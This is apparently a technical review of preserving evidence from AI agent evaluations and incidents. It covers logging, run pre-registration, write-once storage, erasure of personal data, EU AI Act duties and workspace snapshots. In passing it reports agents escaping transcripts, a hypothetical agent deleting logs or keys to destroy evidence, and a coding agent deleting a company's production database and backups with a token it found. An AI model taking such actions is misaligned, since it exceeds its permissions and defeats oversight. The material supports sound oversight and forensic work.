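| Sampling settings and random seeds | Judge how much the score might vary by chance |
| Full transcripts | See how the agent reached each answer |
| Scorer code, reference answers and the version of any model used as a judge | Recompute the score |
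| Failed, interrupted and discarded runs | Tell whether the published runs are typical |

Two evaluations can report the same score from very different evidence. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) proposes measuring how much of a run an outsider could reconstruct and treating that as part of the evaluation's validity.

Transcripts are the largest item and often the most useful. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because a tool was broken, and a pass rate alone doesn't show which. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate also doesn't show how many more tasks the model could solve if engineers put more work into the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) increasingly analyses transcripts alongside its scores.

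A checker also needs results detailed enough to show where a score came from. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with their benchmark, which tests methods for spotting agents that have more privileges than their tasks need. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores on the benchmark's six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every agent scored 0.601 overall, and without that comparison 0.654 would look much more impressive.

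### How evaluation software stores its logs

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, covers much of the table by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates, with the task, model, settings, errors and results. The log also includes the input, output, target answer and score for each test question. Inspect still keeps a log if an evaluation is interrupted, and a retry creates a new file instead of overwriting the old one.

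To save space, Inspect keeps the raw requests and replies exchanged with the model's provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Users can choose to keep them all, which is sensible for results that someone might dispute. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that Inspect has also recorded the provider's ID for each request since early October 2026. Investigators could use these IDs to ask the provider for its own copies.

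The October releases also fixed several problems with what Inspect records. One fix stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript, and another stopped logged messages from changing when an agent later edited them. Logs from earlier versions may therefore have gaps or errors that no integrity check would reveal, which is a reason to record the Inspect version with each result. One of Inspect's clean-up options deletes the logs of interrupted attempts, so anyone who wants to preserve discarded runs has to copy those logs first.

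Inspect does not appear to sign its logs. UK AISI's list of log fields includes no signature or digest of the contents. Users can edit a finished log and save it again, often for good reasons such as correcting a scoring error. Inspect keeps a history of edits to a log's tags and metadata, but stores it in the same file. An evaluator who wants outsiders to be able to detect later changes should therefore sign the log or anchor its digest as soon as the run ends, and again after any correction.

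Some smaller tools have built-in signing. *Verifiable Evaluation*, from insidellms, describes one that creates a manifest for each run and signs statements about it with Sigstore. This protects the runs that an evaluator hands over, but it cannot show how many other runs there were.

### Registering runs in advance

Selective reporting can make a poor result look good even if every published log is genuine. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. If its developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developer could then publish the complete, signed log of a passing run and discard the other four.

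Registration exposes missing runs by fixing the list of runs before they start. The developer writes a plan that lists each run by number, with its model, software, tasks, settings, scorer and pass mark. The plan also includes the number of attempts and the acceptable reasons for excluding one. The developer deposits a digest of the plan with an outside party and later discloses the plan with the results. A checker can then look for a log, or a stated reason for its absence, for every run on the list.

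If the plan is confidential and has few possible versions, the developer should add a long random number to it before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out a pass mark between 1 and 100 by hashing every possible mark.

*falsify-inspect*, a small add-on for Inspect, automates part of this. It hashes an evaluation's pass mark before the run and checks the finished log against that hash, so developers can't quietly lower the pass mark afterwards. They still need a separate list of planned runs to show that none is missing.

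Dai and colleagues show how much it can matter whether a check's exemptions are chosen before or after reading the records. In one set of 115 unaltered records, their check raised 37 false alarms with only the exemptions they had named beforehand, and one after they added further exemptions. The added exemptions may have been reasonable, but the lower figure is weak evidence because the researchers had already seen the records. They therefore fixed the rules and recorded a digest of them before starting 84 new runs, in which the same check raised no false alarms.

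Four attempts failed before the harness started because part of the software did not download. The researchers excluded these attempts from the results but kept the files and ran replacements under new entries, so readers can check whether the exclusions were justified.

Registration can also leave out attempts, because a developer can try a test privately and register it only after finding a version of the model that passes. As with an agent's log, a checker needs an independent record to compare with the list of planned runs. For a hosted model, the provider's count of requests could reveal extra runs. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, an outside evaluator can conduct the official test and count the attempts, but only the developer's computing records would show how many versions it tried beforehand.

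## Storage that refuses changes and deletions

Even if nobody can forge a log unnoticed, an intruder, administrator or agent with the right credentials may be able to delete it, and investigators then can't compare it with another log. Write-once storage prevents this by refusing any request to change or delete a stored object before a set date. Large cloud companies offer it as a setting on their ordinary storage, so developers don't need special hardware.

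### From the request to the refusal

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a retention lock called Object Lock in S3, a service that stores files as objects in containers called buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that the lock requires versioning, in which S3 keeps the old version when somebody uploads a new file under the same name.

Suppose a harness uploads a log called run-17 to a bucket with a default retention period of 30 days:

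1. On 1 July, S3 stores the log as a version with its own ID. It adds 30 days to the creation time and saves the result, 31 July, with that version.
2. On 16 July, somebody uploads a different file under the same name, with a retention period of 60 days. S3 accepts it as a second version, locked until 14 September, and leaves the first unchanged. Anyone who requests run-17 without giving a version ID now gets the new file.
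3. On 17 July, somebody asks S3 to delete run-17, again without a version ID. S3 reports success, but it has only added a delete marker, which makes the file look deleted. Both versions are still there.
4. On 18 July, somebody asks S3 to delete the first version permanently, this time giving its ID. S3 refuses and returns an "access denied" error.
5. After 31 July, the same request would succeed. If nobody makes it, the first version stays where it is.

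The lock keeps the first version of a log but doesn't stop someone from adding a misleading newer one. If a log seems to be missing or wrong, investigators should therefore list all its versions before concluding that the original is gone. Tampering is easier to notice if the harness gives every log file a new name, because any second version is then suspicious.

### Who can lift the lock

Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, people with a special permission can shorten the lock or delete the object. They must explicitly ask to bypass the lock, but AWS's web console does this for them by default. Governance mode therefore doesn't protect a file if an administrator with the permission deletes it in the console by mistake.

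In compliance mode, nobody in the account can delete the version, shorten its retention period or switch it back to governance mode. This applies even to the root user, who has full control of everything else. Compliance mode is the better choice for evidence, because an agent or intruder who obtains an administrator's password still cannot delete the version.

However, mistakes in compliance mode are also permanent. AWS sets a minimum retention period of one day and no maximum. If an engineer locks 2 TB of weights for 30 years instead of 30 days, the company will have to pay about $14,400 to store them, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first. A bucket's owner can also set minimum and maximum retention periods for the bucket.

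A legal hold protects a version until someone removes the hold. It works independently of any retention period, so it suits an investigation or lawsuit of unknown length. In AWS, the same permission lets a person place and remove a hold, so a hold alone is weak protection against an insider. A custodian can set a compliance-mode lock for the minimum time the evidence will be needed and add a hold in case the matter takes longer.

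Delayed deletion is a weaker protection. The service accepts a request to delete something but waits, often for days or weeks, before destroying it. The owner can cancel the request in the meantime. This helps with things that a company cannot lock for years, such as a live database or an encryption key. It works only if somebody notices the request in time and the person who made it cannot also end the waiting period early.

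| Protection | Who can end it early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, except by closing the account |
| Legal hold | Anyone with permission to manage holds |
| Delayed deletion | Depends on the service, and the data is lost once the wait ends |

### Permission to add but not to delete

A harness has to add log files but has no reason to delete them. If its credentials allow only adding, an agent that obtains them can write false entries but cannot remove the true ones. The harness should close its current log file often, because Object Lock protects a file only once S3 has stored it. With a new file every minute, an agent that takes over the machine can reach about a minute of unprotected entries.

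The harness should not be able to set retention periods either. In AWS, a period set on an individual object overrides the bucket's default, so a harness with this permission could upload a log with a one-day lock to a bucket whose default is a year. AWS has separate permissions for retention periods, legal holds, bucket settings and bypassing governance mode, which lets a company divide the work:

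| Role | What it can do | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness or log collector | Add files | Delete files, set retention periods or manage holds |
| Investigator | Read every version | Add or delete files |
| Records manager | Set and extend retention periods | Run agents or write their logs |
| Legal team | Place and remove holds | Change retention periods |

The records manager needs separate credentials, kept on a machine that agents cannot reach. Someone who can change the bucket's default retention setting cannot weaken existing compliance-mode locks but can leave future logs unlocked. Permission to extend retention periods also needs care, because someone could use it to lock useless files for decades at the company's expense.

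A company can also lock a log's digest for much longer than the log itself. Kodathala suggests storing the latest digest from aiAuthZ's audit chain in a locked bucket. The digest is only 32 bytes, so keeping it for ten years costs almost nothing. But the bucket can serve as an anchor only if it belongs to someone other than the operator.

### How locked evidence can still fail

A lock preserves whatever somebody stored, including errors. If a network fault damages a weights file during upload, the damaged file will be locked. The uploader should compare the locked file's digest with the original's before deleting any other copy. If a log contains a false entry, the custodian can add a correction in a new file, and later readers will see both.

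Locks also fail when somebody sets them too late. Changing a bucket's default may not protect the files already in it. In one storage product from the computer maker HPE, a new retention period applies only to files added after the change, according to the company's *Object Lock*. A company that tightens its settings after an incident must therefore also lock the existing evidence, file by file if necessary.

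A lock that is too short has a similar result. The OpenAI agents' activity on government websites, which Asymmetric Security analysed, lasted from March to September 2026. With a 90-day lock, the records from March would have become deletable in June, while the activity continued. The retention period should be longer than it might take to discover an incident, and somebody should extend it or add a hold as soon as they suspect an incident.

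Encryption creates another weak point, because losing the key makes a locked log unreadable even though the file remains intact. An agent that cannot delete a locked log could therefore make it useless by deleting the log's key. Keys need at least as much protection as the files, including a backup in a separate place and a waiting period before deletion.

AWS states that the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to delete the account that contains it. Anyone who can close the account can therefore destroy all the evidence in it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping evidence in an account used for nothing else, giving very few people the power to close it, and placing another copy with a different organisation.

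### Erasing personal data from a locked log

Agents read emails, customer records and medical notes, and their logs often contain what they read. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase data about them. A company that has locked a log in compliance mode for five years cannot meet such a request by deleting the file.

The usual technical solution is to destroy a record's encryption key instead of the record itself. The company encrypts each record with a different random key, then puts the encrypted record in locked storage and the key in a separate store that allows deletion. To erase the record, it destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted data stays in storage until the lock expires, but nobody can read it.

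If the log's hash chain contains a digest of each record's content instead of the content itself, destroying the key doesn't change the chain, so the log can remain verifiable. Someone who kept a copy of a record can also prove that it is genuine by computing its digest and comparing it with the one in the chain.

Someone could guess a very short record from its digest, as with a registered pass mark, unless the company adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. The company should encrypt this number along with the record, so that both become unreadable at the same time.

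Destroying keys to erase data also weakens the lock, because anyone who can destroy keys can make evidence unreadable. Someone could easily get rid of an embarrassing log by filing a false erasure request. A company should therefore require two people to approve each key destruction and check for legal holds first.

#### Two designs for erasure

The Agent Flight Recorder, designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues, encrypts the content of each event and stores it separately from the hash chain. It derives the keys from one master secret. HKDF is a standard function that always produces the same key from the same inputs:

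- key for batch t: K_t = HKDF(master secret, batch ID)
- key for event i in that batch: k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event ID)

Anyone with the batch key can recompute an event's key, so deleting the event's key does not erase the event. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore state that the operator must destroy the batch key or re-wrap the key material.

Their formulas imply that the operator would also have to retire the master secret, because anyone who has it can recompute every batch key. Before doing so, the operator would have to make other arrangements for the batches it wants to keep. Destroying a batch key makes the whole batch unreadable, and each batch held 100 events in the main tests. To erase only one event, the operator would first have to re-encrypt the other 99 under a new key.

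Giving each event an independent random key would avoid this. For 100,000 events, 32-byte keys would take up only 3.2 MB, but the operator would have to back up and protect all of them, whereas the hierarchy needs only one secret. The hierarchy has another limit, which Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every event in the batch.

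Kodathala's aiAuthZ encrypts sensitive content under one master key that the gateway holds. When a row in its log passes the retention period, a redaction program clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in the hash chain, but never deletes the row. The chain still verifies because the row's digest covers the decision and a digest of the content.

Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the procedure he describes deletes the encrypted content and leaves the key in place. If an old backup still contains the row, anyone with the master key can read it.

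| | aiAuthZ | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator destroys | Encrypted content | Keys |
| Smallest unit it can erase | One row | One batch, unless it encrypts the rest again |
| Content in old backups | Still readable with the master key | Unreadable if no copy of the keys survives |
| Content in locked storage | Cannot be erased before the lock expires | Becomes unreadable at once |

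Destroying keys is the better method for logs in locked storage because it also works on copies that the operator cannot change. aiAuthZ's method is simpler and works well when the operator can clear every copy.

#### Does destroying a key count as erasure?

Whether destroying the key satisfies the GDPR is disputed. Nobody can practically recover well-encrypted data without the key, so the person concerned is protected much as if the data were gone. But the encrypted data still exists, and someone may find a forgotten copy of the key or eventually break the encryption. The operator also cannot take back content that an auditor has already decrypted.

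The unencrypted parts of the log, which remain after the key is destroyed, may be a bigger privacy problem than the encrypted content. The Agent Flight Recorder keeps the tool name and time of each event in readable form. An entry showing that an agent opened a patient database at 14:02 might identify the patient when someone combines it with an appointment list. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim that it meets the law. They write that this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the readable details can be linked to a person.

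### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties cover high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

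Article 12 does not prescribe any method of protecting the log, such as hash chains, signatures or write-once storage. A provider could comply with its wording by keeping a text file that its staff can edit. Zhao and colleagues add that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Some financial rules are stricter about storage. AWS notes that regulations can require write-once storage, and that Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under US financial rules.

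Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other law, "in particular" EU data protection law, can change the minimum in Article 19, so a provider cannot assume that the Act overrides a valid erasure request. Article 19 also covers only logs, so a provider could comply with it and still delete the weights that an investigator would need to repeat the behaviour.

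None of these three articles applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

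#### Altering a system after an incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. It is two days for widespread infringements or, as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

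After reporting, the provider must investigate. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, and the text does not explicitly require it to make a copy.

The same paragraph requires corrective action, which will often mean changing the system. A provider can reconcile these duties by preserving the weights, logs and working files before repairing anything. The rule protects less well against accidental loss before anyone recognises an incident, as when OpenAI's team rebuilt a server in early July and erased the agents' messages.

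artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies, so it was not postponed with the logging rules. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, however, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU postponed most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess whether they comply. It can fine a company that disobeys. A company that receives such an order can place legal holds on the files covered by the order, including logs near the end of their six-month retention period.

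## Snapshots of the state an agent can change

Operators cannot lock the files an agent is working on, so they rely on snapshots. Many users of coding agents seem to have had no usable snapshot when they needed one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described at least partly permanent loss, and 29% described recovery that took substantial effort. People are less likely to report a file they restored quickly, so these figures probably overstate how often losses are permanent.

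In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the agent's project folder, so a snapshot of that folder alone would have missed it. The version-control program Git is a weak substitute for snapshots because it skips files the user has told it to ignore and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

### How copy-on-write stores two versions

A file system divides each file into blocks, often of 4 KB, and keeps a list of where the blocks are. Taking a snapshot copies the list and leaves the blocks where they are. Suppose a file consists of blocks A, B and C:

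1. After the snapshot, the live file and the snapshot both refer to A, B and C.
2. The agent changes the middle of the file. The file system writes the new data to a free block, D, and the live file now refers to A, D and C.
3. The snapshot still refers to A, B and C, so anyone who opens it sees the old file.
4. The file system can reuse block B only when no snapshot refers to it any more.

Some systems instead copy the old block elsewhere and overwrite it in place, which preserves the same two versions.

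Suppose an agent has a 100 GB workspace. Just after a snapshot, the live copy and the snapshot each appear to hold 100 GB, but together they occupy barely more than 100 GB of disk. If the agent then rewrites 2 GB, the disk holds the old and new versions of those 2 GB plus one shared copy of the other 98 GB, for a total of 102 GB.

If the agent rewrites the same 2 GB again, the total stays at 102 GB because no snapshot refers to the intermediate version. A second snapshot taken between the two rewrites would preserve that version and raise the total to 104 GB. If the agent rewrote the whole workspace after a single snapshot, the total would reach 200 GB, so the disk needs spare room.

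Sharing blocks between a snapshot and the live files saves space but provides no backup. A fault in a shared block damages both, and losing the volume destroys the snapshot along with the live files.

The savings also depend on how much the system copies at a time. If the agent's 2 GB of changes are scattered through files that total 20 GB, a system that copies whole files will need 120 GB instead of 102.

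### Branching an agent's workspace

A branch is a copy-on-write view that the agent can write to. Agents use branches to try several solutions and keep the best one. Investigators can use branches to experiment on a captured system without changing the original.

Layered file systems such as OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, place an empty writable layer over a read-only one. When a file is first changed, the file system copies the whole file into the upper layer. When a file is deleted, it leaves a marker there that hides the file below. An operator can discard the changes by deleting the upper layer, but OverlayFS has no built-in command for merging them into the lower one. Each further snapshot adds a layer, which makes files slower to find. Zhong and colleagues could not create more than about 50 snapshots with OverlayFS because the list of layers became too long for the operating system.

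Block-level snapshots, available in Btrfs, ZFS and LVM, avoid copying whole files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Btrfs and LVM usually take 10 to 100 milliseconds to create one. However, the operator has to set up the right kind of storage beforehand, and the snapshot mixes the agent's changes with those of every other program. Rolling ZFS back to an old snapshot discards everything that came later, including evidence of what went wrong, so investigators should make a writable clone of the old snapshot and leave the live system as it is.

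Several newer systems are designed for agents:

| System | What it branches | How a branch ends | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | The first branch to commit wins, or a branch aborts | Reads at 1,655 MB/s, or 7,236 in a faster mode | Ordinary file system at 8,800 MB/s |
| YoloFS | Files | The user commits or aborts | Reads and writes within 2% of normal speed | Ext4, a standard Linux file system |
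| Sandlock | Files | Commit, discard or keep for inspection | Runs a trivial command in about 6 ms | Docker, about 44 times slower |
| TClone | Files, memory and desktop | Promote, merge or discard | Forks up to 4.9 and 3.4 times faster | KVM and CRIU, respectively |
| TimeTravelContainer | Files, memory and internal network connections | No commit step described | Clones a running program in 1.03 s | 86.5 s to save and reload it |

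#### BranchFS

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, built for agents that try several fixes at the same time. Each branch keeps its changed files in its own folder. To open a file, BranchFS looks in that folder first, then in the branches above it, and finally in the original workspace. When one branch commits, BranchFS applies its changes to the parent and invalidates the sibling branches. Aborting a branch deletes its folder. Investigators may be more interested in the failed attempts than in the successful one, so an operator should copy all the branches before any of them commits.

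Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace held 100 files or 10,000. Wang and Zheng measured slightly faster writes than on the ordinary file system, but Zhong and colleagues, who built a competing system, measured writes 84% to 85% slower than on Ext4. Both results may be right, because the tests used different request sizes, 64 KB and 4 KB. BranchFS also failed partway through Zhong and colleagues' most realistic test because of a bug.

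#### YoloFS

YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user commits them. The agent can work with the changed files as if they were real, but it cannot commit or abort the session. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in a journal, where it also records any file access it blocked.

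This makes the journal a useful record for investigators. However, YoloFS clears the journal and the stored files when the user aborts a session, so a user who discovers something suspicious should copy both before aborting.

In one test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran 11 routine-looking commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. It accepted the changes in the other three, once because it mistook deleting a source folder for a normal part of deployment. The user could still reject those changes. Without YoloFS, it went ahead in ten of the 11 cases and asked the user in the other. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than they would be among thousands of files.

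#### Sandlock

Sandlock confines individual commands that an agent runs. Wang and Zheng (2026) report in *Sandlock* that it can redirect a command's file changes to a separate copy-on-write workspace, using either its own software or BranchFS. When the command ends, the program that launched it can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Keeping them is the best default for a command that triggers an alarm. The published speed tests cover command startup, process creation, a database and network traffic, but not the copy-on-write workspace, so the workspace's effect on speed is unknown.

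#### TClone

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) branches a running desktop, including open programs and their windows. It is designed for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. It briefly freezes the programs, recreates them in a separate container, and lets both copies share each page of memory until one of them changes it. A user can then promote one branch, merge files from several, or discard them.

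The researchers compared TClone with KVM, which clones a whole virtual machine, and CRIU, which saves running Linux programs to disk and restores them. With TClone, whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. These gains are smaller than those for forking alone because much of each task is spent waiting for the model.

TClone is fast partly because it lets a branch start before writing a lasting copy to disk. Until that copy is finished in the background, the saved version exists only in memory, and a power failure would destroy it. Each later copy contains only the memory pages that changed since the previous one, so an archive must keep the whole series.

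#### TimeTravelContainer

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also forks running programs, but without administrator rights or changes to the operating system. Its authors tested it on a chip-design program that takes over a minute to reload. The 84-fold speedup in the table is relative to that program's own save and reload functions. TClone was compared with dedicated cloning tools, so its smaller ratios do not show that it is slower than TimeTravelContainer.

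Six forked copies of the chip-design program needed 7.5 GB of memory just after forking, compared with 25.1 GB for six separately loaded copies. After each copy had done some work, the forked copies needed 12.2 GB and the separately loaded copies 27.9 GB.

TimeTravelContainer has two ways to set a branch aside. Pausing stops its programs and leaves their memory in place. "Dehydrating" writes to disk only the memory pages that belong to that branch alone. Pages it shares with running branches stay in the common pool, so an investigator who copies only the dehydrated files will miss them.

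### What a disk snapshot misses

Programs keep a lot of information in memory that never reaches the disk, which can include encryption keys, the commands an agent is running, and the text it has just read. Dong and colleagues point out that restoring files without memory also causes errors, because a running program still has in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk. Restoring memory without files causes the opposite mismatch.

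DeltaBox saves the agent's files and running programs as a pair. It takes each checkpoint between two of the agent's actions, when no command is half finished. To return to a checkpoint, it restores the files before restarting the programs. This took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B, a widely used service for running agents.

#### Unwritten data

When a program saves a file, the operating system often keeps the data in memory for several seconds before writing it to disk. If the storage system takes a snapshot during those seconds, the snapshot won't contain the new data. A file system that takes its own snapshots can write this data to disk first, but the snapshot will still miss any data that programs haven't yet passed to the operating system. For example, a harness might hold its last few log entries in its own memory, and these are often the entries investigators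 most want.

Programs can request that the operating system write important data to disk immediately. BranchFS ignores these requests until a branch commits, which is one reason its writes are fast. If the machine loses power before then, the branch may lose data that a program had treated as safely stored.

#### Databases in the middle of a change

Suppose an agent moves 100 customer records by deleting them from one table and then adding them to another. A snapshot taken between the two steps does not contain the records in either table.

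Most databases can recover from this because they write each change to a journal before applying it. When started from the snapshot, the database recovers as it would after a power failure, using the journal to complete or reverse the unfinished change. Engineers call such a snapshot crash-consistent. Recovery works only if the snapshot captures the data and the journal at the same instant. If they are on separate disks and the snapshots were taken two seconds apart, recovery may fail.

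An application-consistent snapshot avoids capturing unfinished work. The operator has the database finish its current work and briefly hold new changes while the storage system takes the snapshot. This is better for routine backups but can be worse for evidence, because the software keeps changing data before the snapshot is taken.

Starting a captured database also changes it. Recovery at startup may remove an unfinished change that was the agent's last action before it stopped. Investigators should therefore keep a copy of the files that is never used to start the database.

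#### Several machines

Snapshots of different machines are rarely simultaneous. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot of machine A at 14:00:00 and one of machine B at 14:00:02. If an agent on A sends B a message at 14:00:01, B's snapshot can contain the message while A's has no record of sending it. An investigator who doesn't know the snapshot times might suspect forgery.

#### Effects on outside services

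Restoring a snapshot of a workspace cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. TClone closes a branch's connections to outside servers when it forks, because a server cannot safely treat two copies as one client. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting network access or requiring approval before a branch affects the outside world. Wang and Zheng propose holding back a command's outgoing web requests until someone commits its file changes, but Sandlock doesn't do this yet.

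Restoring an agent is also risky because it doesn't undo the agent's effects on outside systems. If an agent sent a payment at 14:01 and somebody restores its memory from 14:00, the agent has no record of the payment and may send it again. Investigators then have to get evidence of the first payment from the bank.

### Snapshots for undo and snapshots for evidence

An undo snapshot should be quick to make, quick for the agent or its user to restore, and easy for the software to delete once nobody is likely to want it. DeltaBox automatically deletes checkpoints that the agent can no longer return to, which limits storage use during a long search.

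The agent, the administrators who run it and any automatic clean-up program must all be unable to delete a snapshot made as evidence. If the operator is a party to the dispute, an outside organisation should also hold a copy that the operator cannot delete.

YoloFS, an undo system, rejects an agent's attempts to commit changes or alter the access rules, and commands that run through it cannot bypass it. But its journal is a file on the user's own disk, so a person who controls the computer can delete it. For an undo snapshot to serve as evidence, somebody has to copy it elsewhere, ideally under a retention lock.

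#### Keeping snapshots before anyone suspects an incident

A snapshot taken after an incident may show the damage but not the instruction that caused it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, notes that the text used to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly before or during the agent's action.

Operators could take a snapshot after every step, but the storage needed depends heavily on what they save. Dong and colleagues found that each step of a coding agent changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory. If those shares held for a machine with 100 GB of files and 8 GB of memory, 1,000 steps would produce about 5 GB of changed file data and nearly 1 TB of changed memory.

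Saving files after each step is therefore practical for many operators. They could save the contents of memory only when a monitor raises an alarm or before a risky action, and rely on detailed logs to preserve what the agent read. *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls for more research on reducing the volume of such records while keeping them tamper-resistant.

### One capture, step by step

Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine with 32 GB of memory and a 100 GB workspace. At 14:00, a monitor reports that the agent has used a password it was never given. The responder works from the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine, because capture tools running inside the virtual machine would overwrite some of its memory and depend on software the agent may have changed.

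1. **Stop further writes.** The responder pauses the virtual machine, which stops every program in it and keeps the memory intact. Other machines may still be able to change shared folders or databases, so the responder makes those read-only and turns off automatic deletion.
2. **Save memory, then the disk.** The responder writes the 32 GB of memory to a file on the host. At the 4 seconds per gigabyte that E2B reports for saving its virtual machines, this takes about two minutes. A disk snapshot then takes less than a second. The two match because nothing in the virtual machine ran in between.
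3. **Record clocks and versions.** The responder notes the time on the virtual machine, the host and a trusted time server. If the virtual machine's clock is 90 seconds fast, an entry marked 14:03:10 describes something that happened at 14:01:40. The notes also list the versions of the model, harness, tools and capture software, and who performed each step.
4. **Hash the capture.** The responder computes digests of the memory file and the disk snapshot, puts them in a signed manifest, and sends the manifest's digest to an outside party. At 1 GB/s, hashing 132 GB takes a little over two minutes.
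5. **Copy it to storage under other credentials.** The responder copies the files to an account that neither the agent's machine nor its usual administrators can change, then recomputes the digests there. The paused machine and the snapshot should stay in place until the digests match.
6. **Analyse only a clone.** Investigators make a writable copy-on-write clone of the stored capture and start it without a network connection. They can let the database recover, open files and run the agent again, then discard the clone and make a fresh one.

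The digests cover only the time since about 14:05, so investigators still need logs from outside the machine to find out what the agent changed before the pause.

The virtual machine may also be only part of the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. One possible cause is a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, the documents that the assistant searches before answering. If an employee corrects the entry before anyone takes a snapshot, the firm may fix the problem but lose the evidence of what caused it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise such firms to take a snapshot of the store and logs and to freeze the configuration versions.

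If the firm uses a model run by another company, it cannot capture the memory of the chips that ran the model. It should save its own copies of the prompts and answers, with their times and the model version, and ask the provider to preserve the matching records. If the firm runs the model itself, the responder should save the chips' memory first, where the serving software allows it.

### Stopping an agent at once or preserving its memory

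Switching off the power stops everything on a machine immediately but erases its memory. A normal shutdown erases memory too, and programs often write or delete files as they close. Leaving the agent running lets investigators see what it does next, but the agent may cause more harm and overwrite older evidence.

Pausing a virtual machine is usually the best compromise because it stops the agent within seconds and keeps its memory. It has several limits, though:

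- An agent that runs directly on someone's laptop has no host that can pause it from outside. Capturing memory then means running a tool on the affected computer.
- Pausing one machine does not stop jobs that the agent has started elsewhere or other agents that share its task.
- If the virtual machine runs in a trusted execution environment, the host can read its memory only in encrypted form. The operator needs a capture function inside the protected software, prepared in advance.
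- Customers may depend on other programs on the same machine, and their connections will fail if the pause lasts several minutes.

Forking could shorten the interruption. With a system such as TClone, a responder could freeze the machine briefly, keep a copy for investigators and let the other programs continue without the agent. The researchers have tested TClone for speed and memory use, but not as a forensic tool.

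The right order depends on the harm in progress. If an agent is sending customer data to an outside server, the responder should cut the network connection first and then pause the machine. The agent might change local files in the few seconds between, but a continuing leak would be much worse. If the agent is damaging other systems and nobody can pause it or cut its connection, the responder should switch it off, even though this erases its memory. If it has only deleted files in an isolated test, the responder has time for a complete capture.

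Responders can make these choices quickly only if someone has set the rules beforehand. The person on call needs permission to pause a machine without waiting for a manager, and should have practised a full capture at least once. Frequent snapshots also reduce how much is lost in a sudden stop. If the operator copies a snapshot of the files to separate storage every minute, switching off the power loses the contents of memory and any file versions from the last minute or so, but the logs sent to other machines remain.

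## When several copies depend on the same storage

Snapshots and backups protect data only if they survive whatever destroys the original. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, the same command deleted the backups.

Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database stores its files. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine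 seconds.

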